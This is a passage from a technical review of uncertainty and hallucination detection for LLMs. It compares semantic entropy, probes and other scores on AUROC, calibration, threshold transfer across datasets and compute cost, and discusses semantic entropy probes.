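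*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports that adding the probe consistently improves AUROC. For semantic entropy, however, average AUROC improved only on TriviaQA. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, adding the probe lowered AUROC in seven and widened the target gap in seven. It improved the trade-off between the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers in seven of the 12, as measured by the area under the curve of error rate against share answered.

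Adding the probe improved average token loss much more, raising its AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations. But the combined score was almost the same as the probe's own, so the token loss contributed very little.

The way the researchers trained the combination may explain some of the disappointing results. They fitted the second classifier on the same answers as the probe. A probe usually looks more accurate on its training answers than on new ones, so the second classifier could have learned to rely on it too heavily. On MedicalQA with Ministral, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe 0.569, while the combination scored 0.628, much closer to the probe. The researchers describe the effect as a mild optimistic bias, but in a case like this it could lower the AUROC considerably. Fitting the combination on separate answers would be an easy way to check.

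The study has stronger evidence for the failure it identifies in semantic entropy. On TriviaQA with Qwen, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. If a tenth of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, a system that uses only entropy can't get its error rate below about 10% without refusing every question. The probe gave these tied answers different scores, and the combination's AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. Even here, the target gap grew from 0.045 to 0.077.

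The target gaps need some care. If a system refuses every question, the researchers use the error rate it would have had by answering them all, so a large gap can come from a system that is useless but not unsafe. On MedicalQA with Gemma, six of the seven scores have the same gap, 0.657, which is about what this rule gives when a system answers nothing at any target. The samples are also small, so a system that answers 60 of 150 test questions meets a 5% target with three errors but misses it with four.

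The results support the title in a limited sense. Semantic entropy was the best single score in most comparisons, but it often missed its targets, by an average of 11 percentage points on BioASQ. The results don't show that adding this probe makes selective prediction safe.

### Scores that are not probabilities

If the scores are probabilities, a developer who knows how harmful each mistake is can calculate the best threshold. Suppose letting a wrong answer through does 3 units of harm and blocking a right one does 1. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, showing it does 3p units of harm on average and blocking it does 1 − p. The application should block the answer when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%.

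This rule requires accurate probabilities, and a high AUROC doesn't ensure them. For example, a detector might give three groups of answers error probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5% when their true error rates are 10%, 30% and 60%. It would have the same AUROC as a detector that gives the true rates, because both rank the answers in the same order. But with a threshold of 25%, the first detector would block nothing.

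With enough labelled answers, a developer can correct the scale by recording what share of answers near each score are wrong. This also works for semantic entropy. But the correction depends on the base rate of errors. Even if right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, a score that corresponds to a 50% chance of error when 40% of answers are wrong corresponds to only a 7% chance when 5% are wrong.

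### Using a threshold on different questions

A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for the change fairly easily. A bigger problem is that the scores may also shift when the questions change.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this with 19 scores. They set thresholds on 500 questions from one dataset to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught among 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the differences. A change in base rate alone would not affect this measure, because recall depends only on the scores of wrong answers. With Llama 3 8B, the average errors in recall included:

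| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

P(True) and semantic entropy were equally reliable when the threshold came from other TriviaQA questions. When it came from maths problems, P(True) missed its target by 26 percentage points on average, so a developer hoping to catch 70% of wrong answers might catch 45% or 95%. Semantic entropy missed by seven points. It was one of four scores whose average error stayed below 10 points on both Llama and GPT-4o mini, whichever dataset the threshold came from.

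Stated confidence did poorly even when the dataset stayed the same. Ties are a likely reason, since only a few levels of recall are possible when a model gives most answers the same rating.

These results are good evidence that semantic entropy's thresholds transfer relatively well in catching errors. But Bakman and colleagues' measure doesn't account for right answers, so a threshold could catch the intended share of errors on new questions while blocking far more right answers than before.

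Many scores, especially likelihood-based scores on GPT-4o mini, also became worse at identifying errors when the researchers told models to answer confidently and without hesitation. Typing errors and earlier messages in the conversation had little effect on most methods. A developer who rewrites an application's standing instructions should therefore test the detector again.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the detectors tended to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, and moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking. The share of wrong answers also varied 37-fold across the three subject areas. With 200 answers per area, the easiest area had at most five errors, far too few to set a threshold.

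*Mycelium* (2026), which compares results across hallucination benchmarks, recommends that papers report how they set thresholds along with the detector's score.

### The cost of extra samples

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much compute as answering the question. They compare this to the compute needed for a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Most of the compute goes into the extra samples, and the rest into comparing their meanings. Ten answers require between nine comparisons, if they all mean the same, and 45, if they all differ.

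Whether semantic entropy is worth the compute depends on how often the model is wrong. At the operating point in the first table, running it on 1,000 questions would take about as much compute as generating 10,000 plain answers. Catching each error would then take the compute of about 40 plain answers if 40% of answers are wrong, and about 330 if 5% are.

The running times that Li and colleagues measured for OpenHalDet, with five samples instead of ten, give a more detailed picture:

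| Detector | Extra replies per question | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68 | 173.9 |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 224 | 435.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 443.8 |

Semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as perplexity. This is compatible with the Oxford estimate because the times appear to leave out generating the original answer, which an application has to do anyway. Judging by the time for five samples, one answer takes about 0.9 seconds. Answering a question and computing semantic entropy would therefore take about six times as long as answering alone, while perplexity would add about 5% to the answering time.

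Self-evaluation was slower than its single extra reply might suggest, because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens before the verdict. SAR's listed time of only 5.1 seconds in the full results looks wrong, because SAR also needs five extra answers.

A developer can save compute by running a lightweight detector first and sampling only when its score is unclear. Cherif chose a detector for each question based on its features and reports cutting cost by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality.

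### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, try to get most of the benefit of sampling without drawing extra samples each time someone asks a question. They do the sampling beforehand, on a set of training questions:

1. Draw ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and calculate the semantic entropy by counting.
2. Split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, at the cut-off that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
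3. Record the model's activations as it writes one greedy answer to each question.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict the group from the activations.

Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. Another version reads the activations at the end of the question, so an application can decline to answer before the model writes anything. Training requires no correctness labels, which helps developers who have many questions but no checked answers.

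The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B the source passages for TriviaQA questions, which reduced its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without passages. A simpler explanation for some of the high AUROCs is that a probe can do well on BioASQ by recognising the type of question. Many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings.

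The researchers compared how well these probes and probes trained on correctness labels detected wrong answers. The two were about equal on the datasets they had trained on, with average differences in AUROC of less than 0.03. On other datasets, semantic entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11. The gains were largest in tests with short answers, where the labels relied on word overlap. When the answers were full sentences and GPT-4 or GPT-4o judged them, the gains were 0.02 and 0.06.

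Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't match semantic entropy itself. The March 2026 study shows the size of the loss on newer models:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The semantic entropy probe's AUROC was between 0.04 and 0.09 lower. It also did worse than the correctness probe on two of the three datasets, so a developer who already has labelled answers to similar questions would probably do better to train on those labels. The study used the version of the probe that reads only the question, which Kossen and colleagues had found slightly weaker at predicting entropy. It also trained and tested on the same datasets, so it doesn't test the probes' main claimed advantage, transfer to new datasets. OpenHalDet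 doesn't test this either, because its version of the probe learns from correctness labels.

Later work has moved towards longer text. In 2025, Han and colleagues developed linear probes for long answers, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as a step towards practical use. Four of the six researchers who developed semantic entropy probes also worked on the newer probes, but these learn from correctness labels, which the earlier method was designed not to need.
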